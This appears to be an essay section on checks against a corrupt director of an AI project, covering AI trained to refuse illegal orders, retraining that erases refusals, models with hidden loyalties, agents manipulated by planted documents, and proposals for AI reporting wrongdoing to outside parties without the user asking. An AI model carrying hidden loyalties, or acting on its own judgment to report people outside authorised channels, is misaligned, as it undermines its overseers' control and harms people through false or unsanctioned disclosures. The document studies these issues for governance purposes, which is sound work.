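OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that safeguards for a monopoly also need to cover all its computing power. When the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Its researchers offset about 85 per cent of the fall by moving capacity to other models. They were complying with the new rules, but a director who faced a restriction on one model could do the same.

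### AI that refuses

Developers could also build the check into the AI workers. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and to refuse requests to evade security or insert hidden loyalties. An AI workforce trained this way might be better at refusing than people are, because all the copies would refuse together without having to organise, and none would have a family to support or a contract up for renewal.

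But the law is not always a clear guide. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, said he was only 90 per cent sure the United States Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. An AI may also lack the context to know whether an order is illegal, and some dangerous orders are legal. Filan also worried about too much obedience to the law, because the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson accepted that automating a government and its army would settle such questions in advance, perhaps badly. He suggested that AI might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith.

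An international project's immunity could keep it out of national courts, and no country's law would clearly govern its work. The member states could instead train its AI to uphold the project's treaty and to refuse the same short list of forbidden orders as human staff. Even that list would need exceptions. Researchers have to create models with hidden loyalties to test methods of detecting them, and an AI that always refused to help would obstruct work that protects against a corrupt director. Forethought suggests that AI could assist with such research if several people approved it.

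The main weakness of relying on AI to refuse bad orders is that a developer can retrain it. If a director dismisses an engineer for objecting, she still objects and still knows what he asked for. Retraining could remove an AI worker's objection and any record of it overnight. Its refusal protects the project only if people other than the director control the retraining, and those people need independence, information and secure jobs. The project would still need human staff as a check, though AI that refuses bad orders can make them more effective.

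### Whether AI systems should report wrongdoing

If an AI refuses an order, the director can still try another way. Forethought therefore proposes that AI should also alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Researchers have tested how readily language models send such reports without the user asking them to. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea in principle but argues that AI should report only under clear rules, through authorised channels.

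Slavkovik and colleagues start from the idea that an AI has at least two masters, its producer and its user. The producer can monitor and modify both its behaviour and its internal workings, while the user can observe and adjust only its outward behaviour. An AI might therefore report the user to the authorities, or report the producer to its users and regulators. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users mainly as a privacy issue, with examples such as a smart speaker that records people plotting a terrorist attack. They reserve the term "whistleblowing" for reports about the producer.

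The director of an AI project would both instruct the AI as a user and lead the organisation that could modify it. This is the worst case for an AI whistleblower, because the person it might report could also decide what it considers worth reporting.

Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a procedure that resembles the UN's. The AI can send a report to internal compliance staff, to an independent auditor or to a regulator. For the report to count as protected whistleblowing, all of the following must be true:

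- The report discloses something that the AI would normally have to keep secret.
- It goes through an authorised channel.
- The AI had privileged access to the information.
- It alleges significant wrongdoing by the producer.
- The claim is coherent, and reliable evidence does not contradict it.
- It goes to internal compliance first, unless the matter is urgent.

A report that meets these tests leads to an investigation. The system replaces the AI's identity with a pseudonym and logs every attempt to look up the identity. Revealing a secret by any other route counts as an unauthorised disclosure.

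When the accused runs the organisation, the proposal's requirement to report first to internal compliance has the same fault as the UN's rule, although the report can move up to the auditor or regulator if compliance fails to act within set limits. An AI's report about a director should go straight to the independent recipients who would receive such a report from staff.

False reports are a more serious problem for AI than for people because AI agents make so many decisions. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If agents wrongly reported misconduct in one decision in a million, investigators would receive about 1,000 false reports a month, several times the number of cases that Anthropic's human reviewers now see. Investigators might soon stop reading the reports carefully. They also could not treat agreement among agents as confirmation, because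 copies of one model may all make the same mistake for the same reason.

Someone could also manipulate the AI. An official who wanted to remove an honest director might plant forged documents where an AI agent would find them. A dishonest director might tell the agents that the board had approved a secret project, which they might be unable to check. If he had already made them secretly loyal to him, they could accuse his opponents and stay silent about him. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that hostile outsiders might use the reporting channel to extract confidential information.

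Producers have few reasons to voluntarily build a channel through which an AI can report wrongdoing. It costs money, adds a security risk and gives outsiders information the producer would rather keep private. Slavkovik and colleagues want regulators to decide what AI may report. They also ask whether whistleblower protection laws cover engineers who design an AI to report wrongdoing, and who is liable if the AI wrongly reveals a secret. They describe their own procedure as only a sketch.

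Investigators should treat an AI's report as a lead, not as proof. They could use it to learn which instruction to look for and when someone gave it, then check the records and question the people involved. It would help if the project had to store a sealed copy of each model outside the director's control. Davidson suggests something similar so that auditors can later test old models with better methods. The copy would also let investigators question the original model even if the director had retrained the one in use.

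On those terms, the members of a global project should let its AI report certain orders, starting with the short list of orders that staff must refuse. A narrow list would produce fewer false alarms than a general duty to report anything suspicious. The people who receive these reports would also need enough technical help, independent of the director, to judge whether a report was true.
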